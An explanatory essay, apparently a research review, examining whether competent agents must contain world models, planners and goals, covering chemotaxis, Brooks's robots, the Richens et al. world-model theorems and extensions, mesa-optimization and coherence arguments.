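Bacteria find food using something close to a running sum. *Escherichia coli* swims in roughly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends reliably, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often and its run lasts longer, so its random walk drifts towards food.

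This only works if the bacterium responds to changes in concentration and not to the overall level. If an experimenter suddenly raises the concentration everywhere, the bacterium tumbles less for a while and then returns to its original rate, even though the concentration stays high. Biologists call this exact adaptation. The receptors that detect food carry chemical tags called methyl groups. Enzymes add tags when the receptors are less active than a set level and remove them when the receptors are more active. The number of tags therefore reflects the sum of past errors, and it stops changing only when activity returns to the set level. The background concentration has the same role as the unknown push in the room.

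Baltieri and colleagues note that biologists use the internal model principle to explain this kind of adaptation. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth said that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but that the mathematical models they write down are simple dynamical systems.

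The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied a similar idea to machines. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that explicit models of the world get in the way when engineers build simple intelligent behaviour, and that robots should instead use "the world as its own model". He built robots from layers of simple behaviours that all ran at once. One robot's lowest layer steered it away from nearby objects. A second layer made it wander, and a third picked out distant places and steered the robot towards them, correcting its course when the lowest layer diverted it.

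Another of his robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its parts coordinated largely by responding to the physical situation. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search for a can, and when something came between the fingers, the hand closed. Herbert needed no stored plan of these steps, because each one produced the conditions that triggered the next.

Brooks's robots are good evidence that useful behaviour in a cluttered, changing place does not require a central model or planner, but weaker evidence about competence in general. A robot can use the world as its own model only while its sensors can detect the relevant part of it, and they cannot detect the consequences of an action the robot has not yet taken.

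### A quarter of a million small programs

These examples show that some simple rules work, but not how common such rules are. *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) tested every possible rule up to a certain size on one task, in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two ports. In the version tested, the better port gives a reward on 55% of visits and the worse one on 5%. At each step, the ports have a 5% chance of swapping roles, without any signal to the animal.

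The optimal strategy is Bayesian. After every visit, it updates its estimate of the probability that each port is the better one, then chooses the port with the higher probability. Doing this exactly requires unlimited precision. Ma and Hermundstad instead examined programs with two to five internal states. Each state specifies a port to visit, the state to enter after a reward and the state to enter after no reward. After they removed duplicates and programs that broke down, 268,536 remained.

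The best two-state program is "win-stay, lose-go", which returns to the same port after a reward and switches after a failure. With these settings, it earns a reward on about 38% of visits, compared with 30% for random choice. A four-state program that switches only after two failures in a row earns a reward on about 42%. An animal that always knew which port was better would earn one on 55%.

Ma and Hermundstad called a program good if it beat win-stay, lose-go, and 4,230 programs (1.6%) did. Only 58 of these had a structure that approximated the Bayesian update. The internal states of the others could not be ordered to represent growing confidence in one port or the other. Good performance on this task is therefore weak evidence that a program tracks probabilities.

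The threshold is low, however, because the 4,230 programs only had to beat a two-state rule, not come close to the optimum. Ma and Hermundstad also chose settings that left a large gap between that rule and the optimum. When the ports swap more often, win-stay, lose-go performs about as well as the optimal strategy, because old information soon becomes useless.

*Trust your gut* gives a clearer example of a simple rule that is nearly optimal. It compares foragers that use Bayes's theorem to estimate the food supply with foragers that respond only to their own energy reserves, and finds that the second kind do almost as well. An animal's reserves rise when it eats and fall as it uses energy, so they reflect its recent luck. Like the running sum, they provide a memory of the environment without a separate process of inference.

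### Late feedback and new goals

In most of these cases, the environments differ in only a few ways that matter, such as the size of a push, the background concentration of food or the identity of the better port. Offices differ in many more ways, but Brooks's robots needed only a few local measurements to choose their next movement. Feedback also arrives quickly, so a rule can correct a bad action before the action does much harm. The wall-following rule for mazes similarly relies on the wall always being within reach.

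Delay can make a successful rule fail. If each temperature reading reaches the room controller two steps late, the same rule with the same running sum becomes unstable, because the controller is still responding to an error that its earlier corrections have already removed. With a push of 1, the room becomes 3.5 degrees too warm, then about 3.6 degrees too cold, then 4.2 degrees too warm, and the swings keep growing.

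Weaker corrections would make the room stable again, but it would take longer to settle. The alternative is prediction. A controller that remembered its last two corrections and had an estimate of d could calculate the present temperature from the old reading:

x(t) = x(t−2) + u(t−2) + u(t−1) + 2d

Wonham mentions that the engineer Otto Smith built an internal model into a predictive control scheme. Engineers still use Smith's method for systems with long delays. Such a controller predicts the effects of its own actions, so it has a simple world model. It still has no planner, because it calculates one correction from the predicted temperature without comparing alternatives.

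A simple feedback rule can handle only some changes of goal. The room controller can handle a new target temperature if someone turns a dial, because holding 22 degrees is the same task as holding 20 with a different starting error. It could not handle an instruction to have the room warm by five o'clock using the least electricity. For that, it would need information about how long the room takes to heat up and how much electricity each heating schedule would use.

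Win-stay, lose-go has no setting that can be adjusted to change its goal. If the animal's task became to find the port that delivers rewards less often, the program would keep returning to the wrong one. Ma and Hermundstad count four separate changes between this program and its opposite, "win-go, lose-stay". A two-state program has only four transitions, so changing the goal means replacing the whole rule.

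## Does success at many goals require a model of the world?

A simple rule such as win-stay, lose-go serves only one goal. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as part of its input and acts to achieve it, so the same policy can serve many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any policy that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain accurate information about what each action does. The proof assumes nothing about how the policy works inside or how it was trained.

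The result depends on the choice of goals. The three-state machine needed no information about its world because each goal included its own solution. The goals in this theorem don't include information the policy needs about which of two courses of action is more likely to work.

### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the policy takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The policy can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. A world model here is a set of estimates of P for every combination of state, action and next state, with a known limit on the error.

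The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal puts several of these in order, and a goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The failure rate δ is a form of regret. A policy has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of success at every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible policy succeeds at some goal 80% of the time, a policy with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at it at least 60% of the time.

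Suppose that a policy meets this standard, that it never chooses at random, and that n is more than 1. Its behaviour then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works half the time (P = 0.5) and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.07 if the policy is optimal. The limit rises to 0.10 if the policy achieves only half the best success rate (δ = 0.5), and to 0.22 if only a tenth (δ = 0.9). For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the maximum number of sub-goals (n) grows, so deeper goals compensate for a high failure rate.

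The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the estimate from an optimal policy's choices can be off by up to 0.014, more than P. The proof relies on repeated attempts, and goals of this depth allow 50. An event with a 1% chance will probably not happen in 50 attempts, so an optimal policy would make the same choices if the event were impossible.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 30% of the time. The robot's assigned goal is to take either action A or action B, then push the door ten times. If it took A, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it took B, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

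The robot cannot influence how often the door opens. It can always get back to the closed door for another push, because every state is reachable and there is no deadline. The only choice that affects its best possible chance is therefore the first action, which commits it to one alternative:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action | Allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
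| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B | B |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | B | A or B |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | A | A or B |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A | A |

An optimal policy switches from B to A at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives the correct estimate, 0.3. A policy with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse alternative as long as its chance is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

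More pushes narrow the range, but they also make the goal deeper. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the first action adds one more. Ten pushes therefore give a goal of depth 21, and 50 pushes give a depth of 101.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole world model. The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only these either-or goals.

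### An experiment with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each length. They simplified the goals so that each offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, such as the door opening twice in a row or staying shut five times in a row.

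The agents failed completely at some of the goals no matter how long they were trained, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, and with goals of depth up to 50, its average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000.

Much deeper goals hardly reduced the errors, which were still 0.155 and 0.031 at a depth of 600. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials should give an error of about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience and not from the method.

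Every agent in the experiment planned with a built-in explicit model, although the method used only the agents' choices. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover an agent's model, even if the agent is unreliable, but it is not evidence that systems built without a model acquire one.

### Goals that need no model

A policy that pursues only immediate goals does not need a world model. The second theorem in *General agents contain world models* covers goals that the policy must achieve by the next step. Suppose a lamp has two switches and the goal is to have it on after one press. An optimal policy only has to press whichever switch works more often. If it presses the left switch, an observer learns that the left is at least as good as the right, but both might work every time or almost never. Richens and colleagues proved that even a complete list of an optimal policy's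 choices for such goals sets no limit on any single probability.

A single distant goal can require just as little information about the environment. A policy that moves at random eventually reaches every state, so with no deadline it is optimal for the goal "eventually reach the exit". A policy needs information about the environment when it has to choose between courses of action that can fail.

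### New goals and new environments

Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others.

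Suppose that pressing a button usually turns on a lamp, and that the reading on a light meter rises in the same step. An agent that knows how often a press leads to each combination of lamp and reading can pursue any goal about the two as well as possible. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp affects the meter or the meter controls the lamp. But if somebody disconnects the meter, the lamp will stop working only if the meter controls it. Richens and colleagues use a similar case, in which two variables change together, to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

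### Random choices and occasional failures

Many trained systems choose some of their actions at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to such policies by checking which first action the policy is more likely to take. The failure rate must be below 0.5, because a policy that chooses its first action by coin toss can achieve at least half the best success rate at every either-or goal, even though its choices give no information about the environment.

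The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, an optimal policy's error can be up to 0.11 instead of 0.07. With a failure rate of 0.4, it can be up to 0.18 instead of 0.09. Cifuentes finds this reasonable, because a policy that mixes several strategies can avoid learning exactly which one is best.

Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals a policy must be good at. The original proof treats a goal such as "at most 25 openings in 50 pushes" as a list of every permitted sequence of results, about 6 × 10^14 in all. Cifuentes proved that goals with only two sequences are enough, much like the runs of successes and failures in the 2025 experiment.

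For example, if a door opens 30% of the time, the chance of one opening is 0.30, of three failures in a row 0.34, and of four failures in a row 0.24. An optimal policy would choose the goal of three failures over the goal of one opening, but one opening over four failures. These two choices show that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. With more such choices, the error for a deterministic policy shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

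These proofs still require some success at every goal they use. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, requires only low average regret, so a policy can fail completely at some goals. It also allows the policy to make random choices.

Nayebi treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%. A policy that backs the better side 90% of the time wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Its regret, the percentage by which it falls short of the best possible 0.8, is 7.5%. A policy with lower regret must back the better side more often. But if the chances are 51% and 49%, a policy can back the worse side every time and have a regret of only about 4%, so low regret on close bets is little evidence that a policy can tell which side is better.

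Under this assumption, the upper bound on the average error has two main parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The other grows with the average regret and does not shrink with depth, because a policy could do well on average while failing every goal that concerns one door. Asking more questions about that door would then never reveal how often it opens.

### When the policy cannot see the state

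Cifuentes also extended the theorem to policies with incomplete observations. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the policy, because the goals still refer to the true states. A policy that moves at random will eventually push the door ten times, even if it cannot detect the door. Without a deadline, random movement works as well as any other strategy, so the policy's first choice is still the only one that matters.

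Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive. The policy can achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has. A penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. The theorem also fails if the goals refer to observations instead of true states. If every state looks the same, a policy can be optimal at all such goals without any information about what its actions do.

Nayebi replaces questions about hidden states with predictions about observations. Each test specifies a series of actions and a possible observation, and the policy bets on whether the observation will follow. A policy with low average regret must usually bet on the more likely outcome, except when the chances are nearly even. These bets do not reveal the probabilities themselves, because the best bet is the same whether an observation has a 70% or a 90% chance.

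Nayebi recovers the probabilities by offering the policy a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the policy chooses the test over a 65% lottery but chooses a 75% lottery over the test, the probability is likely between 65% and 75%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error (root mean square) is at most 0.05.

A similar argument applies to memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but some event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. If the policy's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way, and its regret averages at least 37.5%. A policy with lower average regret must therefore have different memory states after the two histories.

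All of these are prediction tasks, so it is not very surprising that a policy needs predictive information to do well at them. Nayebi accepts that the conclusion depends on the tasks, since a policy need not preserve distinctions that no task tests.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for goals that are not predictions. Their agent receives its goal but no label for which of several environments it is in. Suppose every good policy must pass through a certain state in two of these environments, and the best actions there for the same goal differ between the two. An agent that performs close enough to optimally in both must then have different memory contents in each when it reaches that state.

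They illustrated this with a small maze where a corridor forks into an upper and a lower arm. In one version, the up and down controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent knows which arm to reach but not which version it is in. A trained network without memory often failed to commit to either arm, so it succeeded in only 19% of runs, while always choosing the same arm would have given 50%. Networks with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of runs, and a memoryless network that received the version as an extra input succeeded every time.

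Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each network's internal state at the fork. Its accuracy was 48% on the first arrival, no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor reveals the version. After a network with memory had tried an arm and come back, the accuracy was 97% to 100%.

This illustrates the theorem but doesn't strictly test it, because no agent in the maze can meet the theorem's standard without already knowing the controls. The theorem compares the agent with one that does know them, and requires the expected loss to be less than half the loss from a wrong turn. On its first arrival, an agent that doesn't know the controls must take the wrong turn at least half the time in at least one of the two versions.

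A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that an observer could decode the immediate effects of actions from the agent's memory. However, most of this conclusion is already contained in the theorem's assumption that the memory has enough information to predict how well each action would do at a set of one-step test goals.

### Accurate in some places only

A policy that is good at some goals and bad at others may have accurate information about only part of its environment. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) argues that this is the normal case, and that a single failure rate for all goals is unrealistic. The paper proves that a suboptimal deterministic policy that responds only to its goal and the current state cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level as goals get deeper.

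This proof excludes less than it seems to, because such policies have no memory. They always take the same action in the same state, so they fail even at a goal as short as "push this door, and later pull it". A policy with memory can achieve that goal, but its small shortcomings still compound over longer ones. If it does 99% as well as possible at each sub-goal, it does only about 5% as well as possible at a chain of 300.

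Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, meaning one combination of state, action and next state. Their goals offer a choice between exactly r successes in n attempts and exactly r + 1. If the policy's choices fit the true probability closely enough for a chosen δ below 0.5, the method certifies the transition. The error of the estimate is then at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

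For P = 0.5, 100 attempts and a δ of 0.01, the new limit is about 0.008, compared with 0.05 for the original theorem. The advantage disappears at higher failure rates. With a δ of 0.2, the new limit is 0.09 and the original is 0.06. The second term also does not change with the number of attempts.

Certification requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, because it involves checking that the policy's choices fit that probability. The method is therefore useful for auditing a system in a simulator or another environment that somebody already understands, but not for discovering unknown facts about an environment from an agent's behaviour.

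Lu and colleagues also show that some outside check is necessary, because when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. For example, a driver who heads for a closed bridge may be doing what a good driver would do if the bridge were open.

The largest test used a maze of 625 cells, with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent took a nearly optimal route to the key and the door, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. As in the 2025 experiment, the agent planned with a built-in model. The result shows that certification can find the accurate parts of such a model, but it provides little evidence about systems without one.

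### Containing a model and using one

The method in *General agents contain world models* estimates a world model from a policy's choices alone, so it gives the same estimates for any two systems that behave the same way, even if one is a planner and the other is a lookup table. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the policy uses the model for anything, such as planning.

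A fairly small table can show the difference. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts, each combination has 50 useful values of k, which makes 100,000 either-or goals. A table could store the best first action for each goal in 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Suppose a system looks up its first action in this table and then moves at random.

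By Cifuentes's argument, an observer could recover every transition probability from this system's choices to within about 0.11, because the system is optimal at all 100,000 goals. Yet the system just reads one row and then, in effect, tosses coins, without ever predicting anything. It contains a world model only in the sense that someone could work one out from its rows.

This system would fail at many other goals of the same depth, such as following a set route without a wrong turn. The theorem's full assumption covers those goals too, and their number grows so fast with depth that a table for all of them would be impossibly large. A size limit would therefore rule out the full table, much as Altair's cap on description length does. But the theorem has no such limit, and its proof needs only the either-or goals that the small table covers.

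Compressing the small table brings it closer to an explicit world model. For each transition, the 50 stored actions switch from B to A at most once, so the table could store just the switching point. That leaves 2,000 numbers, and dividing each by 50 gives an estimate of a transition probability, so the table now describes what each action does instead of listing responses. None of these theorems shows that compression has this effect in general.

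The results are still stronger than the "as if" results that Wentworth refused to count. An observer can attribute beliefs of some kind to a policy that acts at random, but nobody could recover the environment's true probabilities from it. However, these theorems do not prove that a policy has the separate component Wentworth required. Even Nayebi's result on "informational modularity" shows only that a policy's memory must keep the distinctions each group of tasks needs, not that it keeps them in separate parts.

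Poor performance also does not prove that a system lacks a model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could know a great deal about its environment and still choose badly because of errors in its planning. Their method could then miss what the agent has learned, but examining its internal workings might reveal it.

As in the closed bridge example, the difference between containing a model and using one would matter if the environment changed. If the door jammed, a planner could revise one part of its model, but with a lookup table, somebody would have to correct every row whose best action depended on that door.

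## Does it also require planning and goals?

Nobody appears to have proved that a competent system needs a planner or goals of its own. The world-model theorems show that success at many goals requires accurate information about what each action does, but a system can act well by following plans that something else made beforehand. The goals in those theorems also come from outside the policy, so the theorems cannot show that it has any of its own. The case that competence also requires planning and goals rests mainly on arguments about what training tends to produce and how very capable systems behave.

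### Planning in advance

Suppose a robot moves on a five-by-five grid. Walls fill the middle column except for a gap in the top row, which leaves a room of ten squares on each side. The robot can go up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. It has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right corner in as few moves as possible. The shortest route goes up, through the gap and down, and takes 12 moves.

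One version of the robot has a planner. It stores a map, with one bit for each of the 25 squares, and a search program. The program finds every square the robot can reach in one move, then in two, and so on until it finds the target. This takes at most 84 checks, four for each of the 21 open squares.

A second version stores action values for this one target. An action value is the number of moves the robot will need if it takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. Each of the 20 other open squares has four action values, so the robot stores 80 numbers. At the bottom of the second column, the values are 11 for up, 12 for right or down (where the robot hits a wall and stays in place) and 13 for left. The robot takes the action with the lowest value.

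A training method called Q-learning can fill in these numbers without a map. The robot starts with every number at zero and wanders. After each move, it replaces the number for the action it took with 1 plus the lowest number at the square where it landed. Correct values appear next to the target first and spread backwards until they reach the start. The trained robot doesn't have to look ahead, because each number already counts the moves left to the target.

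A third version is goal-conditioned. It stores the best next move for every combination of the 21 possible targets and the 20 other squares, 420 moves in total, and looks up one move at a time.

The second robot barely meets the definition of a planner, because it only compares predicted scores for four actions. An engineer could replace the four scores at each square with the best action without changing the robot's behavior. The third robot stores its moves in this form, with one action per square, for every target.

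Now suppose the block at the bottom of the middle column moves to the top. This closes the old gap and opens a new one, so the shortest route takes only 4 moves. If someone reports the change to the first robot, it updates two bits of its map and finds the new route on its next search.

The second robot goes up to the old gap and pushes against the block forever. Of its 80 numbers, 35 are now wrong and 4 belong to a square that has become a wall, while the new gap has no numbers. If the robot were still learning, it could recover, but only by bumping into things and revising one number at a time. The third robot's 200 stored moves for journeys between the rooms all come from routes through the old gap, although some still happen to be right.

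| | Planner | Action values | Goal-conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 25-bit map and search program | 80 numbers | 420 moves |
| Work before acting | Up to 84 checks | Compare 4 numbers | 1 lookup |
| New target | Search again | Learn a new table | Change the input |
| Moved wall | Change 2 bits and search again | Correct 35 numbers and add 4 | Check over 200 moves |

The differences grow with the grid. With 1,000 rows and columns and few walls, the map takes about 125 kilobytes and the third robot's list of moves takes about 250 gigabytes. The planner uses less memory but more computing time, since one search may need 4 million checks.

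In the two-room grid, however, a short rule avoids both drawbacks. If the target is in the other room, the robot goes to the row with the gap and crosses over. Otherwise, it heads straight for the target. Given any position of the gap in the column, this rule finds a shortest route between any two squares without searching. A robot can therefore cope with a moved wall without a planner.

### When training favours search

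More varied tasks may not have a rule as convenient as this one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that training on more varied tasks is more likely to produce a system that searches. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained model that does this is a mesa-optimizer, so it has a planner and a value representation.

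They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so 10 bits narrow 1,024 policies down to one. Suppose that training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can tune heuristics, but it has to divide that work among all N situations. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search process that contributes x bits in whichever situation arises. The total for each situation is

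(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 20 kinds of situation, the best option is a search process worth 10 bits, which raises the total for each situation only from 500 bits to 505. With 200 kinds, the best option is to devote all of P to search, which gives each situation 100 bits, compared with 50 from heuristics alone.

Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. The rule for the two-room grid covers five layouts and every target, so training would only have to find it once.

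Their other argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a model's size limits how much it can store. If any square of the five-by-five grid could be a wall, there would be 2^25 layouts, or about 34 million. A table of the best moves for all of them would fit in about 5 gigabytes. A ten-by-ten grid has 2^100 layouts, far too many for any table, but the search program would be no longer than for the smaller grid. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a general maze-solver even if training used only one maze, because a list of every turn in a long maze might take more space than the program.

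Limits on running time have the opposite effect. Search is slow, so a penalty on time favors models that rely on heuristics worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, each used only once per answer, so a small circuit does little computing, whereas a short program with a loop can run for a very long time.

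This matters for Altair's cap on description length because a short program with loops can still run a long search, while a small network that produces each action in a fixed number of steps has little time to search. Such a network can search for longer if it has memory that carries intermediate results from one step to the next.

Training may also fail to find a search process that would be useful. Most training methods improve a model through many small changes, and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it was generally better for most of the optimization to happen during training than when the model runs, because developers spent far more computing on training many models than on running them. They suspected that chess was different, and that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search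 to play well. Such arguments give some reason to expect search in some trained systems, but they do not prove that any particular system contains it.

### What the hardness of planning implies

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) showed that some worlds with compact descriptions have no short, fast policy that does well. It constructed a family of worlds in which no circuit of polynomial size can do well in general, even if doing well means earning only a modest fraction of the best possible reward.

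In these worlds, the policy plays an expert who must convince a referee that a claim is true. The referee asks random questions, the expert answers one bit at a time, and the policy gets a reward only if the referee accepts. The world's description is short because the referee follows simple rules. The claims can concern any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An expert with unlimited computing power can get the referee to accept true claims, but almost never false ones.

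If a small circuit could play the expert, anyone could test a claim by simulating the conversation many times and checking whether the referee ever accepted. Small circuits could then solve every problem in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it, so the result depends on that assumption.

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives a similar result and describes the same trade-off as in the grid. A system can work out its whole policy beforehand, which may take too much space to store, or work out one action at a time, which may take too long. For tasks with a limited number of steps, working out one action at a time needs only polynomial memory.

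In the worlds Allender and colleagues constructed, a small system that does well must therefore compute for a long time before at least some of its actions. This nearly shows that competence can require planning at run time, but a long computation need not consist of generating and comparing plans. These worlds are also built around extremely hard puzzles, and more ordinary environments may have regularities that a system can exploit with short rules.

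Results about the difficulty of finding a policy imply less. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that finding a policy within a fixed margin of the optimum from a compact description is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as problems that provably take exponential time. But as Liberatore points out, the difficulty of finding a solution implies nothing about its size. For example, no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop, yet the answer for any one program is a single bit. Similarly, a world can have a short, fast and excellent policy that nobody could feasibly calculate from a description of the world, though evolution or training might still find it.

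Other results explain why a small system might store a model and plan with it. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs worlds around logic puzzles in which a fairly small network with a fixed number of layers can represent the world's model but, under standard assumptions, not the optimal policy. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes worlds that have one continuous variable and simple dynamics but an optimal policy with exponentially many pieces.

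Some experimental evidence also supports this. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) compared how accurately networks could approximate the dynamics, rewards and optimal action values in simulated physical environments. The errors were consistently smaller for the dynamics and rewards than for the optimal action values.

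Feng and Zhong also constructed worlds in which the model and the optimal policy are both simple but the optimal action values are hard to compute. A system can therefore act optimally without being able to calculate how much reward to expect, just as someone can correctly follow a long series of easy instructions without being able to work out how it will end. Ranking finished outcomes is easier than calculating expected reward, and the simple model in these worlds already includes that ranking.

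### Coherence arguments

The usual reason to expect competent systems to rank outcomes is that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Suppose a trader prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap. Starting with an apple, the trader pays for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple. The trader ends up with an apple again but three pence poorer, which philosophers call a money pump.

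In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about consistent preferences between lotteries, which give certain outcomes with certain probabilities. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
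- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.

An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, and we can infer the utilities from its choices. If the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0.

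This much is proved, but to conclude that competence requires a value representation, one would also have to show that competent systems meet the four conditions, and that they do so because something inside them ranks outcomes. Money pumps support only the first step. *General agents contain world models* does not need that step because it assumes only competence, and it cites evidence that the agents of the time did not satisfy rationality conditions of this kind.

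### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if every history in which it twitches exactly as it does has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. The trader also maximises expected utility, given a utility function that favours paying to go round in circles. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a bottle cap, which trivially optimises for behaving like a bottle cap.

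One reply is to specify in advance which outcomes count, such as the fruit and money the trader ends up with. Paying for a series of trades that ends where it began is then wasteful. But this assumes that the system has preferences about such outcomes, which is much of what the argument was meant to establish. In Altair's set-up, the performance measure specifies which outcomes count, so any policy that performs well comes close to maximising that measure. However, the ranking of outcomes might exist only in the test and not in the policy.

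Writers on AI risk have cited theorems as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another available to it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, does not involve dominated strategies. It assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, and Thornley argued that money pumps do not force them to be.

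Suppose an agent cannot rank job A against job B, even if the salary for either rises slightly. An indifferent agent, by contrast, would take the job with the higher salary. The agent that cannot rank them might swap A for B, and then B for a version of A with slightly lower pay, which is worse than the job it started with. It can avoid this money pump by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Its preferences can stay incomplete, but it has to remember what it has turned down.

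John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent can still miss out on gains. They treat incomplete preferences as several rankings, each with a veto. For example, suppose the agent will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first is worth +3 on one ranking and −1 on the other, and the second is the reverse. The vetoes block both offers. If the agent commits in advance to accepting whichever offer comes, it gains an average of 1 on each ranking.

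An agent that makes this commitment acts as if it were adding the two rankings together. Wentworth and Lorell argued that such agreements push incomplete preferences towards completeness. Their argument is a good reason to expect a single utility function in an agent that already has several rankings and can commit itself, but not to expect a system with no rankings to acquire one.

### Long tasks and wanting

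Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, based a different argument on behaviour alone, making no claim about a system's internal workings. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he counts a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

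He argues that long tasks in a large and surprising world keep running into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that reliably completes them must find ways around the obstacles and return to the same target each time. He calls this wanting, so he expects it to develop along with the ability to complete long tasks.

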